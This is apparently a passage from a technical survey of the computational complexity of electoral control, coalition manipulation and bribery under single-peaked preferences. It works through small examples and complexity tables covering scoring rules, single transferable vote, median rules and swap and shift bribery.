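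Suppose candidates p, c and d are running, at positions 0, 4 and 10 on a line. The organiser can add candidates u at 6, v at 8 and w at 12. Of the 17 voters, six are at 0, two at 4, three at 7.5, three at 8.8 and three at 12. Each voter supports the nearest running candidate.

| Newcomers | p | c | u | v | d | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | – | – | 9 | – |
| u | 6 | 2 | 3 | – | 6 | – |
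| v | 6 | 2 | – | 6 | 3 | – |
| w | 6 | 2 | – | – | 6 | 3 |
| u and w | 6 | 2 | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |

Here p always gets 6 votes, so b is 5. The algorithm finds f(c, u) = 1. Candidate u gets 3 votes between c and d, so f(u, d) = 1. Candidate d also gets 3 votes between u and w, so f(d, w) = 2. The last candidate, w, has 3 votes, so two newcomers are enough. The algorithm rejects every plan that includes v, who always gets 6 votes. One newcomer is never enough, although each of the three reduces d's score.

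For 20 candidates, the procedure takes at most a few million simple steps after counting the votes. Stopping a candidate from being the sole winner is easier, because the organiser never needs more than three new candidates, so a computer can try every group of up to three. Two can become the target's neighbours and hold the target's score down, and the third can match that score.

### Splitting the voters into two groups

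An organiser can also divide the voters into two groups that hold separate first rounds, whose winners then meet in a final in which everybody votes. Brandt and colleagues studied this attack under Condorcet voting and under Llull's rule, which gives each candidate a point for every rival they beat or tie with head to head. Under both rules, deciding whether the organiser can make p win is NP-complete for arbitrary rankings but solvable in polynomial time for single-peaked ones. When voters with single-peaked rankings are ordered by their favourites' positions on the axis, the Llull winners are the candidates from one middle voter's favourite to the other's. The winners of each first round therefore form a block of the axis. The algorithm tries every choice of the four candidates at the ends of the two blocks. These candidates divide the axis into at most nine regions, counting each of the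 four as a region. The number of voters in a first round whose favourites lie in each region is enough to determine its winners, so the algorithm can try combinations of these numbers instead of every division of the voters.

The attack may still be impractical. For m candidates and n voters, the proof allows for roughly m⁴n⁷ combinations, or about 10²⁶ with 20 candidates and 1,000 voters. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that splitting the voters is also NP-complete under approval voting with arbitrary ballots. Brandt and colleagues' method does not work for interval ballots because it requires knowing each voter's favourite.

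### Coalitions in parliamentary elections

In a parliamentary election, an organiser may care more about the strength of a coalition than about any one party. *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each voter supports their favourite among the parties running and that parties receive seats in proportion to their votes. The organiser may add or delete up to k parties to help a given coalition reach a target share.

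Adding opposition parties or deleting coalition parties can never help the coalition, because neither brings it any votes. Adding coalition parties or deleting opposition parties can help, but both problems are NP-hard for arbitrary rankings. They are also hard in a stronger sense, W[1]-hardness, so researchers do not expect an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with k and is otherwise a fixed power of the input size.

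Barr and colleagues then turn to symmetric single-peaked rankings, where parties and voters have positions on a line and each voter ranks the parties from nearest to farthest. A voter's ranking depends only on which side of the midpoint between each pair of parties the voter stands. Ten parties have 45 midpoints, which divide the line into at most 46 bands. Voters in the same band have the same ranking, so at most 46 rankings are possible, compared with 512 under ordinary single-peakedness.

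Both problems are easy for these rankings. Opposition parties divide the coalition's parties into separate stretches of the axis, and the organiser never needs to add more than two parties to any stretch. If a plan adds more, the leftmost and rightmost additions are enough. A voter who prefers a party between them to every opposition party also prefers the left one to all the opposition on the left, and the right one to all the opposition on the right, so that voter stays with the coalition. This argument works for any single-peaked rankings. Since new parties in one stretch do not affect the coalition's votes in another, a dynamic program can divide the k additions among the stretches.

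When the organiser deletes an opposition party, each of that party's voters moves to a neighbouring party. The coalition gains nothing if both neighbours are opposition parties that stay in the race, so the organiser only has to decide how many parties to delete from each end of each stretch of consecutive opposition parties.

The problem becomes harder if the organiser also wants a favoured party to hold a certain share of the coalition's votes. Deleting coalition parties can then help, since their votes may go to the favoured party. If the coalition is contiguous on the axis, all versions are still easy. Otherwise, they are NP-hard when the input gives only the number of voters in each band. Barr and colleagues give an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of voters, but it keeps a table of every combination of vote counts for the coalition and the favoured party. With a million voters,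 that is about 10¹² combinations.

Many countries also exclude parties that fall below a minimum share of the vote. *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) shows that under such a threshold, adding opposition parties or deleting coalition parties can help the coalition after all, but computing how is hard. For example, a new opposition party may pull an existing one below the threshold, and a small coalition party that withdraws may pass its otherwise wasted votes to a partner. Adding or deleting voters remains computationally easy, even for arbitrary rankings.

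In one example with 75 voters, a party needs 15% of the votes to win seats. The favoured party has 20 votes and its coalition partner has 10, which is too few for seats. Two opposition parties have 25 and 20, so the coalition holds 31% of the votes that count. Removing the larger opposition party raises this share to 73%, but the partner then has more votes than the favoured party. Removing the smaller one raises it to only 62%, but the favoured party then has half of the coalition's votes.

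## Choosing ballots as a coalition

Under approval voting, every member of a manipulating coalition that wants p to win should approve only p. According to *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (2013), this is also the best ballot when the coalition cooperates with an organiser who wants p to win. This holds whatever the members' weights, and also when voters may approve only intervals, because {p} is always an interval.

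A coalition that wants to stop candidate d from winning can approve everyone except d only if d is at an end of the axis, because otherwise the ballot has a gap. As in control, the coalition only needs to try each rival in turn, here with every member approving only that rival.

A coalition backing p does not need to know how other people will vote, since the same ballot is best in every case. However, Walsh showed that if only the probabilities of the other ballots are known, deciding whether p's chance of winning exceeds a given number is NP-complete under approval voting.

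Single-peakedness can therefore make manipulation easier only under ranked rules, where a voter who puts p first still has to put some rival second.

### Three candidates

When voters can rank candidates in any order, manipulation by a weighted coalition is NP-complete under every scoring rule that gives second place more points than last place. This result covers Borda and veto with three or more candidates, but not plurality. Brandt and colleagues credit it to a 2007 paper by Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra.

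Under veto, the difficulty comes from having to divide the coalition's weight evenly. Suppose the candidates are a, b and p, the coalition has a total weight of 2K, and the other voters have a total weight of K and all rank p last. For p to win or tie, a and b must each be ranked last by coalition members with a total weight of at least K. The coalition must therefore split into two groups of equal weight, which is the NP-complete number-splitting problem from earlier sections.

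This situation cannot arise when voters are single-peaked. If p is in the middle of the axis, nobody can rank p last, so p always wins or ties. If p is at an end, nobody can rank the middle candidate last, so p can win or tie only if no voter outside the coalition ranks p last. In either case the coalition doesn't need to split its votes, although one maverick is enough to make the problem hard again.

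Faliszewski and colleagues determined which three-candidate scoring rules remain hard. For the vector (α₁, α₂, α₃) and single-peaked voters, the problem is NP-complete if

α₁ − α₃ > 2(α₂ − α₃) > 0,

and is in P otherwise. Subtracting α₃ from all three numbers does not change the winner, because every candidate loses the same number of points. We can therefore assume that last place is worth nothing. The problem is then hard exactly when second place is worth something, but less than half as much as first place.

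| Scoring vector | Value of second place relative to first | Arbitrary rankings | Single-peaked rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), plurality | 0 | easy | easy |
| (3, 1, 0) | 1/3 | hard | hard |
| (2, 1, 0), Borda | 1/2 | hard | easy |
| (3, 2, 0) | 2/3 | hard | easy |
| (1, 1, 0), veto | 1 | hard | easy |

### Why the boundary is at one half

The coalition can move p to the top of any single-peaked ballot and rearrange the candidates who were above p so that the ballot still fits the axis. Those candidates are now below p, and the candidates who were already below p keep their places, so p's margin over each rival is at least as large as before.

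If p is at an end of the axis, only one single-peaked ranking puts p first, so every coalition member casts that ranking. This works for any scoring rule and any number of candidates.

Now suppose that p is between a and b. Every voter outside the coalition ranks p first or second. A voter who ranks p first gives α₁ points to p and α₂ to the two rivals together. A voter who ranks p second gives α₂ points to p and α₁ to the rivals together. If second place is worth at least half as much as first, then α₁ ≤ 2α₂, and in both cases the rivals together get at most twice as many points as p. Adding up all these voters gives

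score(a) + score(b) ≤ 2 · score(p).

The two rivals cannot both be ahead of p. If a is ahead, every member of the coalition votes p > b > a. Each unit of weight then gains p α₁ points on a, the most any ballot can gain, so if these ballots fail to elect p, no others would succeed. Candidate b cannot overtake p, because b was not ahead and gains no more points than p does.

Under (3, 1, 0), a voter who ranks p second gives three points to a rival and one to p, so both rivals can be ahead of p. Suppose a voter of weight 35 ranks a > p > b, another of weight 35 ranks b > p > a, and the coalition has total weight 14. If every member puts p first, p rises from 70 points to 112. Each rival starts with 105 and can gain at most 7 without overtaking p, but the coalition's second places are worth 14 points in total, so the coalition has to divide them equally between a and b.

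| | a | p | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the other two voters | 105 | 70 | 105 |
| Coalition weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, split 5 + 2 and 4 + 3 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Coalition weights 6, 5 and 3, split 6 and 5 + 3 | 111 | 112 | 113 |

The coalition with weights 6, 5 and 3 fails by one point, because no group of its members has total weight 7. Under Borda, the other two voters would give each candidate 70 points, and p would win however the coalition arranged its second places.

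The number-splitting problem is hard only when the weights have so many digits that the list of possible totals becomes unmanageable, and the NP-completeness result relies on such weights. With smaller weights, a computer can go through the members one at a time and record every total weight that some group of them can reach. For 100 shareholders with a million votes between them, this takes at most about 100 million simple steps.

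If all voters have equal weight and there are only a few candidates, the coalition only has to choose how many members cast each ranking, which takes polynomial time. The problem can become hard again as the number of candidates grows. Under Borda with arbitrary rankings, it is NP-complete even for two manipulators of equal weight. When rankings are single-peaked, one or two manipulators can find their ballots in polynomial time, according to a 2016 result by Yang and Guo reported by Elkind and colleagues, who in 2022 listed the case of three or more manipulators as an open problem.

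### Any number of candidates

Brandt and colleagues extended the three-candidate result to scoring rules for any fixed number m of candidates. Their theorem again depends on whether rivals on both sides of p can be ahead at once.

Suppose that voters with a total weight of W₁ have favourites to the left of p and rank p in place i. Since their rankings are single-peaked, they rank everyone on the right below p. For each unit of weight, p can fall behind a rival on the left by up to α₁ − αᵢ points, but gains at least αᵢ − αᵢ₊₁ on every rival on the right. Suppose also that voters with a total weight of W₂ have favourites to the right of p and rank p in place j. Rivals on both sides can be ahead of p only if

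(α₁ − αᵢ)W₁ > (αⱼ − αⱼ₊₁)W₂ and (α₁ − αⱼ)W₂ > (αᵢ − αᵢ₊₁)W₁.

Multiplying these inequalities removes the weights:

(α₁ − αᵢ)(α₁ − αⱼ) > (αᵢ − αᵢ₊₁)(αⱼ − αⱼ₊₁).

Both i and j must be at least 2. Their sum can be at most m + 1, because p needs at least i − 1 candidates on the left and j − 1 on the right. If no such pair satisfies the final inequality, all the rivals ahead of p are on one side, and every member can cast the same ballot. This ballot ranks p first, then the candidates on the side without those rivals, then the candidates on the rivals' side, with each side ordered from nearest to p to farthest. The full proof reaches the same conclusion by adding up voters who rank p in different places.

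If some pair does satisfy the inequality, the problem is NP-complete for most scoring vectors. The exceptions are vectors that give the same number of points to every place from second to just past the middle, or more precisely to place ⌊(m − 1)/2⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. Assume again that last place is worth nothing. The problem is then easy for these vectors in three cases, and NP-complete otherwise:

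- Second place is worth nothing.
- Second place is worth as much as first.
- Every place from second to second-last has the same value, which is at least half that of first place.

With three candidates, i and j must both be 2, and the inequality reduces to the condition above. Under Borda with four candidates, taking i = 3 and j = 2 makes the left side 2 × 1 and the right side 1 × 1, so the problem is hard. Borda is therefore easy with up to three candidates and hard with more, while plurality and veto are always easy.

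The proof by Faliszewski and colleagues for four-candidate Borda uses the axis a, b, p, c and a coalition with a total weight of 2K. The other voters give 14K points to a, 32K to b, 29K to p and 33K to c. The only two ballots worth casting are p > b > a > c and p > c > b > a. Both rank p first, which raises p to 35K, so b can gain at most 3K and c at most 2K without overtaking p. If members with a total weight of z cast the second ballot, b gains 4K − z and c gains 2z. Both limits hold only if z = K, so the coalition must again split its weight equally.

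The inequality also explains why the difficulty under (4, 3, 2, 0, 0) depends on where p stands on the axis. If p is in the middle, i and j can be at most 3, and no combination satisfies the inequality. If p has one candidate on one side and three on the other, then i = 2 and j = 4 are possible, and they satisfy it, with 1 × 4 on the left side of the inequality and 1 × 0 on the right side.

Voters may also leave some candidates tied. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that, under the standard definition of single-peakedness, allowing ties never makes weighted manipulation of a scoring rule harder, for any of four ways to award points to tied candidates. But they report that Menon and Larson found that ties do make manipulation harder in many cases under a looser definition, where voters rank only the candidates in one stretch of the axis and leave the rest tied for last.

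### A rule that becomes easier with more candidates

Under 3-veto, each voter gives one point to every candidate except their bottom three. Faliszewski and colleagues found that when voters have single-peaked preferences, manipulation is easier with six candidates than with five.

| Candidates | Scoring vector | Arbitrary rankings | Single-peaked rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | easy | easy |
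| 4 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | easy | easy |
| 5 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | hard | hard |
| 6 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | hard | easy |
| 7 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | hard | easy |

With three candidates everyone ties, with four the rule is plurality, and with five it is 2-approval, which an earlier section showed to be hard.

With six candidates on the axis a, b, c, d, e, f, a voter's top three can only be {a, b, c}, {b, c, d}, {c, d, e} or {d, e, f}. Suppose the coalition prefers e. Both sets that contain e also contain d, so the coalition cannot help e without helping d. Candidate f gets a point only when e does, so f can never be ahead of e. The best choice is therefore {d, e, f}, which gives nothing to a, b or c. With seven candidates, every voter's top four include the middle candidate, who gets a point from everyone. The preferred candidate can win or tie only if every voter outside the coalition also gives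 that candidate a point.

More generally, suppose each voter supports a fixed number of candidates. Brandt and colleagues' theorem implies that weighted manipulation is hard for single-peaked voters if this number is at least two but less than half the number of candidates, and easy otherwise.

Faliszewski and colleagues use 3-veto to warn that a problem that is hard with five candidates may not stay hard with more. Some papers assume it must, because one can add dummy candidates who have no chance of winning. But under 3-veto, each extra candidate also gives every voter one more point to award. With a sixth candidate, single-peaked voters' top choices always reach the middle of the axis.

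### Single transferable vote

Single transferable vote counts ballots in rounds. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and those ballots go to the voters' next choices. Walsh showed that weighted manipulation of this rule stays NP-hard for single-peaked voters, and this holds even when p is at an end of the axis.

An election with the axis a, b, c shows how his proof works. A voter of weight 41 ranks b > c > a, one of weight 28 ranks a > b > c, and another of weight 28 ranks c > b > a. The coalition, whose members have weights 10, 8, 6 and 4, wants c to win. The table shows the first-round totals.

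| Coalition's first choices | a | b | c | Eliminated first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c from all members | 28 | 41 | 56 | a | b |
| a from 8 and 4, c from 10 and 6 | 40 | 41 | 44 | a | b |
| a from 10 and 4, c from 8 and 6 | 42 | 41 | 42 | b | c |

If a is eliminated first, b receives all of a's votes and wins. The coalition therefore needs b to be eliminated first, so that b's 41 votes go to c. To keep a in the race, the coalition must give half its weight to a, its least preferred candidate. All the coalition's weights are even, so any unequal split leaves a or c below b.

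The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a coalition can stop b from winning. Both results also apply to plurality with a runoff between the top two candidates, which is equivalent to single transferable vote when there are three candidates.

These are again worst-case results, and Walsh (2010), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, also measured the cost of manipulating the rule experimentally.

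### Median voting

A single-peaked electorate could avoid these problems by electing the middle voter's favourite, because no voter can then gain by lying. In the seven-voter example, the voters' favourites in order are a, a, a, c, c, e, e, so c wins. A voter who favours e wants a winner further right, but naming d instead of e leaves c as the winner, and naming a makes a win, which is worse for that voter.

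No lie by a coalition can benefit all its members either. Suppose that several members lie and the winner moves from c to someone further left. At least one of them must have switched from naming c, or someone to the right of c, to naming someone to the left of c. This member's true favourite is c or someone further right, so the member prefers c to the new winner. The same argument applies if the winner moves right.

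This protection comes from voters' incentives, not from computational hardness. A coalition that wants p to win under median voting can immediately compute its best strategy, which is for every member to name p. But at least one of the members who would have to lie to do this would be better off with the result of honest voting.

Elkind and colleagues describe a family of such rules, which Moulin identified in 1980. For n voters, the organiser adds n − 1 fixed votes, often called phantom voters, and elects the median of all 2n − 1 votes. With half of the phantoms at each end of the axis, this is ordinary median voting. If all the phantoms are at the status quo, the status quo wins unless every voter wants to move in the same direction. For a fixed axis, Moulin proved that these are the only rules that treat voters equally, never elect a candidate when there is another that every voter prefers,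 and never reward a voter for lying. The axis must be fixed in advance because otherwise a manipulator's ballot could change it.

Even so, an electorate may be unable to switch to such a rule. Honest ballots also do not prevent control. In the seven-voter example, an organiser who removes the two voters on the right makes candidate a the median. A briber can also target the voters near the median.

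Walsh gives four other reasons why an electorate might not want the median candidate:

- The median ignores how strongly voters feel.
- The organiser may not know each voter's favourite. Someone searching for a house online, for example, may enter only a price range.
- People may want a rule such as Borda, which also considers candidates lower down the rankings.
- The median candidate may turn out to be unavailable, in which case the organiser needs a ranking of the others.

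The last reason is weak if the organiser has complete rankings. With an odd number of single-peaked voters, the organiser can remove the winner, find the median candidate among those who remain, and repeat until every candidate is ranked. The second reason matters most for approval voting, because an interval ballot does not show which of the approved candidates the voter likes best.

### Median rules for interval ballots

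Lederer looks for rules that work like median voting when voters report intervals. He mostly interprets a voter's interval as a set of equally liked favourites, and assumes that the voter likes candidates further from it on either side no better than nearer ones.

Approval voting can reward lying under this interpretation. Suppose that on the axis a, b, c, two voters approve only a, three approve only b and four approve only c. Candidate c wins with four approvals. If the two voters who approve only a prefer b to c, they can approve {a, b} instead, and b wins with five approvals.

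Lederer's central condition, robustness, rules this out. If a voter drops the leftmost candidate from their interval, the winner must either stay the same or move from the dropped candidate to the next one in the interval. Likewise, dropping the rightmost candidate can only move the winner from that candidate to the one on its left. Approval voting violates this condition. If both voters on the left drop b from {a, b}, the winner changes from b to c, but robustness allows only a change from b to a. Lederer proves that no voter can gain by lying under a robust rule, as long as intervals are sets of equally liked favourites.

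Lederer then characterises a class of robust rules that generalises Moulin's. For each candidate x, a voter counts as 1 if the voter's whole interval is at or to the left of x, and as 0 if it is entirely to the right. If the interval contains x but continues further right, the voter counts as a fixed number between 0 and 1. The rule elects the leftmost candidate for whom the average over all voters reaches a set threshold. Lederer shows that these are the only robust rules that also satisfy four other conditions. Under one of them, reinforcement, if two separate groups of voters would elect the same candidate, the combined group must elect that candidate too.

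The endpoint-median rule is the only rule in this class that meets two further requirements. A candidate must win if more than half of the voters report that candidate alone, and if all the intervals overlap, the winner must come from the overlap. The rule replaces each interval with two votes, one for each end, and elects the median of these votes. In the nine-voter election, it elects b without anyone having to lie.

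In the running example, three voters report {a, b}, two report {b, c, d} and two report {d, e}. The 14 endpoints count as three votes for a, five for b, four for d and two for e. The seventh and eighth votes are both for b, so b wins, as it does under approval voting.

The guarantee against lying no longer holds if voters use approval thresholds. The two voters who report {b, c, d} rank c first and b second. If both report only {c}, the endpoints become three votes for a, three for b, four for c, two for d and two for e. The median is then c, which both voters prefer to b.

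## Bribing voters who rank the candidates

Bribing voters who rank the candidates can be even simpler than bribing approval voters. When preferences are single-peaked, only the voters' favourites matter under many rules based on head-to-head contests, so the briber only has to count how many favourites lie on each side of the preferred candidate p.

A candidate is a weak Condorcet winner if, for each rival, at least half of the voters prefer the candidate to that rival. A Condorcet winner needs more than half against every rival, so an election can have several weak Condorcet winners but at most one Condorcet winner.

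### The median fact

Suppose that n voters have single-peaked rankings. Let L be the number of voters whose favourite is to the left of p on the axis, and let R be the number whose favourite is to the right. Then p is a weak Condorcet winner exactly when

L ≤ n/2 and R ≤ n/2.

To prove this, first assume that both conditions hold, and take any rival to the right of p. Every voter whose favourite is p or someone further left prefers p to this rival, because voters rank candidates to the right of their favourite in order, with the furthest right ranked lowest. There are n − R such voters, which is at least half. The same argument works for rivals on the left.

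Now suppose one condition fails, say R > n/2. Every voter whose favourite is to the right of p prefers p's right neighbour to p, because that neighbour is either the favourite or lies between the favourite and p. More than half of the voters therefore prefer the neighbour to p, so p is not a weak Condorcet winner.

A middle voter's favourite always meets both conditions, so a single-peaked electorate always has a weak Condorcet winner. If six voters' favourites are a, b, b, d, d and e, then b, c and d are all weak Condorcet winners, although nobody ranks c first.

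### Moving the median

Brandt and colleagues use this fact to find the smallest successful bribery. If neither L nor R exceeds n/2, p has already won. Otherwise only one side exceeds n/2, because L and R add up to at most n. If it is the right side, the briber picks R − ⌊n/2⌋ voters from that side, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down, and has them put p first. They can do this with a single-peaked ranking wherever p is on the axis.

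Suppose that one of nine voters has p as favourite, two have favourites to the left of p and six have favourites to the right. At most four voters may remain on the right, and each bribe removes at most one, so the briber needs at least two bribes. Two are enough, because if the briber gets two of the six voters on the right to rank p first, two favourites are to the left of p, three are at p and four are to the right, and the fifth favourite from the left is p.

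The briber can choose any two of the six voters on the right, because all the voters on the larger side are equally useful. Under approval voting, the briber has to compare ballots by how far they reach along the axis.

If voters charge different prices, the briber therefore buys the cheapest ones on that side. If they have different weights but every bribe counts the same, the briber buys the heaviest. In the weighted case, L, R and n are total weights instead of numbers of voters.

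### Weights and prices together

When voters have both weights and prices, neither choice is always best. Suppose that the six voters on the right have these weights and prices, and that the other three voters have a total weight of 10:

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Price | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The total weight is 34, of which 24 is on the right, so the briber has to move a weight of at least 7. Buying the heaviest voter costs 10. Buying the cheapest voters first, until their weight is enough, takes voters 6, 4 and 3 and costs 8. The best plan is to buy only voters 3 and 4, which costs 7.

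This is the knapsack problem, in which one must decide whether some subset of a set of objects has at least a given total weight and at most a given total price. It is NP-complete, and Brandt and colleagues show that it translates directly into this kind of bribery. The axis does not make the problem easier, because using it has already reduced each voter on the larger side to a weight and a price.

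As with weighted manipulation, the problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. If the prices are small, for example, a computer can again go through the voters one at a time, recording the greatest weight that each total price can buy. Faliszewski and colleagues likewise found that plurality bribery with weights and prices is easy to compute if either the weights or the prices are small enough.

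### Bribes that may not put p first

In negative bribery with ranked ballots, a bribed voter may put the briber's preferred candidate p first only if they already did. The briber can still move the median by bribing voters on the larger side of p to put p's neighbour on the other side first.

In the example with nine equal voters, the briber moves two voters from the right to p's left neighbour. Four voters then favour candidates on each side of p and one favours p, so p wins. But if the voter who favours p had favoured a candidate on the left instead, no bribery could succeed, because one side would always have at least five of the nine voters. Negative bribery also fails if p is at an end of the axis and has not already won, because there is no candidate on the other side.

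An ordinary briber can move more voters to p than necessary without harm, but a negative briber who moves too many voters from one side to the other makes the other side too large. When all voters have the same weight, the negative briber can avoid this by stopping as soon as the first side is small enough. With different weights, it may be impossible to stop at the right point.

Brandt and colleagues prove that the problem is then NP-complete. In their construction, the axis is a, p, c, every voter puts a first, and the voters' weights add up to 2K. The briber may bribe everyone, but a bribe helps only if the voter then puts c first. Since nobody puts p first, p becomes a weak Condorcet winner only if the voters who put a first and those who put c first each have a total weight of exactly K. The briber therefore has to split the weights into two equal groups, the same NP-complete problem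 that makes weighted manipulation hard. An ordinary briber would have all the voters put p first.

The table shows all eight combinations for weak Condorcet winners when voters are single-peaked, with "hard" again meaning NP-complete.

| Voters | Ordinary bribery | Negative bribery |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no prices | easy | easy |
| Prices only | easy | easy |
| Weights only | easy | hard |
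| Weights and prices | hard | hard |

When voters have weights but no prices, forbidding some bribes makes the briber's task computationally harder, because the efficient algorithm uses those bribes.

### Which rules this covers

The results in the table apply to every rule that elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners when voters are single-peaked. Brandt and colleagues show that this includes Llull's rule and several other well-known ones:

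- Maximin compares each candidate's worst head-to-head result and elects the candidate for whom it is best.
- Young's rule elects the candidate who can become a weak Condorcet winner after the removal of the fewest voters.
- Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the voters, counting one disagreement for each voter and each pair of candidates that the voter orders the other way. It elects the candidate at the top, or several candidates if there are several best rankings.

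The list also includes Schwartz's and Fishburn's rules, two variants of Nanson's rule, and versions of Black's and Dodgson's rules that use weak Condorcet winners.

The original rules of Black, Dodgson and Nanson are not on the list. Suppose one voter ranks b > a > c and another ranks c > b > a, which fits the axis a, b, c. Both b and c are weak Condorcet winners, but these three rules elect only b. So does Copeland's rule, which is like Llull's except that a tie earns less than a win. But all four rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and a single-peaked electorate with an odd number of equally weighted voters always has one, so the same bribery algorithm works for them in that case.

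When voters can rank the candidates in any order, bribery under Llull's rule is NP-complete, with or without weights and prices. Voters can rank different groups of rivals above p, so the briber cannot treat the voters as interchangeable.

Bribery under Kemeny's rule is harder still, because even finding the winner is hard. Majorities can form a cycle. If three voters rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1, so every ranking of the candidates contradicts some majority. With many candidates, there is no known fast way to choose which majorities to contradict.

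Deciding whether p wins under Kemeny's rule is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ. A computer could solve any problem in this class in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to one batch of NP questions. When the bribery limit is zero, the problem is to decide whether p already wins, so all eight kinds of bribery are at least as hard as deciding the winner. Control can be even harder. Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues (2018) show in *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* that control problems for Kemeny's rule are typically complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which contains Θ₂ᵖ.

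When voters have single-peaked preferences, majorities never form a cycle, so some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of candidates. No other ranking can disagree with fewer voters on any pair, so this ranking is a best one, and its top candidate is a weak Condorcet winner. Single-peakedness therefore makes it easy to find the winner. It also makes ordinary bribery easy, unless the voters have both weights and prices.

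### Scoring rules

Under scoring rules, a voter's lower choices can matter as well as the first. For three candidates and single-peaked voters, *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* (2015) shows that bribing weighted voters without prices is easy for exactly the same scoring rules as weighted manipulation. Borda and veto are therefore easy to bribe in this setting, but the rule with the vector (3, 1, 0) is not.

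Plurality, which gives no points for second place, follows the same pattern as the table above. Plurality bribery remains NP-complete for single-peaked voters who have both weights and prices, as mentioned earlier. Faliszewski and colleagues note that it also remains NP-complete when the voters are weighted and the briber is negative.

### Paying for swaps

So far, a voter has charged the same price for any new ranking. In *Swap Bribery*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009) introduced a model in which the briber pays for each swap of two neighbouring candidates in a ranking. Each voter may set a different price for each pair. In a restricted version, shift bribery, the briber may only move p up. Both problems are NP-hard under many rules when rankings are arbitrary, and Elkind et al. ask for natural special cases that are easy.

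Single-peaked elections are one such case. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Swap and Shift Bribery in Structured Elections*, require all rankings to fit the original axis after the bribery. They are mainly interested in the lowest cost of making a losing candidate win as a measure of how well that candidate did, which involves no actual bribery.

The next table applies this measure to the seven-voter example from the first section, under any of the rules that elect weak Condorcet winners. Three voters rank a > b > c > d > e, two rank c > b > d > a > e, and two rank e > d > c > b > a. Each swap costs 1.

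| Preferred candidate | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites further left | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Favourites further right | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fewest ballots to change | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fewest swaps | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Candidates a and b each need one changed ballot to win, but b is much closer when measured in swaps. One of the voters who favour c can make b the favourite just by swapping b and c, while making a the favourite takes four swaps.

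Under shift bribery, a and e cannot win. On a single-peaked ballot, p cannot move above a candidate who is between p and the voter's favourite on the axis. For example, a voter who ranks c > b > d > a > e can move a above d, but moving it above b as well would make c and a the top two candidates, and they are not adjacent on the axis.

To find the cheapest swaps, the briber needs to know what each voter would charge to rank p first. Moving p to the top may not be enough. Suppose p is c and a voter ranks e > d > c > b > a. Moving c up two places gives c > e > d > b > a, which does not fit the axis. Swapping d and e fixes this, for a total of three swaps.

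The 2020 paper uses dynamic programming to find the cheapest ranking that fits. It fills the new ranking from the top, so the candidates placed so far always form a block of the axis that contains p. Let A(i, j) be the lowest cost of filling the top places with the block from the i-th to the j-th candidate. The last candidate added must be one of the two at the ends of the block, so

A(i, j) is the smaller of two sums: A(i + 1, j) plus the cost of placing i, and A(i, j − 1) plus the cost of placing j.

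If p is at one end of the block, only the candidate at the other end can be the last one added. The cost of placing a candidate is the total price of swapping them with everyone outside the block whom the voter originally ranked higher. In the example, placing c first costs two swaps. Placing d next costs one, because e is the only candidate outside the block whom the voter ranked above d. Placing b next would cost two.

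The same table helps find the cheapest way to make a voter rank some candidate to the left of p first, or some candidate to the right. These options matter because a voter may charge a lot for swaps that involve p. The briber must then assign each voter to the left, to p or to the right, with at most half of the voters on either side. For each pair of left and right totals, this is a minimum-cost flow problem, like sending goods through a network with limited capacity at the lowest cost. The briber can solve each problem in polynomial time, and so can try every pair.

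Elkind and colleagues show that when rankings are single-peaked, swap and shift bribery are easy for rules that elect the weak Condorcet winners, whatever the prices. Maximin is one of these rules, and with arbitrary rankings even shift bribery is NP-hard for it. They also show that both problems are easy under plurality. This was already known for arbitrary rankings, but the older algorithm may produce rankings that do not fit the axis.

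### Shift bribery under Borda

Under Borda, each time p moves up one place, p gains a point and the rival whom p passes loses one. Finding the cheapest set of shifts is NP-hard for arbitrary rankings, even if every shift costs 1. For single-peaked rankings and the same prices, Elkind and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm:

1. Try each possible number w of points for p to gain. This fixes p's final score and therefore each rival's surplus.
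2. On each side of the axis, work outwards from p. For each rival with a surplus, find the ballot in which p can pass that rival with the fewest shifts, and make those shifts. Repeat until the surplus is gone.
3. If these shifts give p more than w points, reject this value of w. If they give p fewer, make any other allowed shifts until p has gained w.

The two sides are independent because each ballot only lets p pass rivals on one side. On that side, p passes the outermost rivals first. Suppose p can pass a rival with one shift in ballot A but needs three in ballot B, because p has to pass two rivals further out first. A plan that makes the three shifts in B can instead make only the first two of them and the single shift in A, which costs the same and passes the same rivals. If the plan also used A, the briber can move those further shifts to B. Choosing the shorter option therefore never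 rules out a cheapest plan.

In the seven-voter example, d is the preferred candidate. The three voters who favour a cannot move d up, because b and c lie between a and d. The two who favour c can move d above b and then above c, and the two who favour e can move d above e.

| Borda scores | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shifts | 14 | 17 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| After two shifts on one ballot with c first | 14 | 16 | 17 | 15 | 8 |
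| After one shift on each ballot with e first | 14 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 6 |

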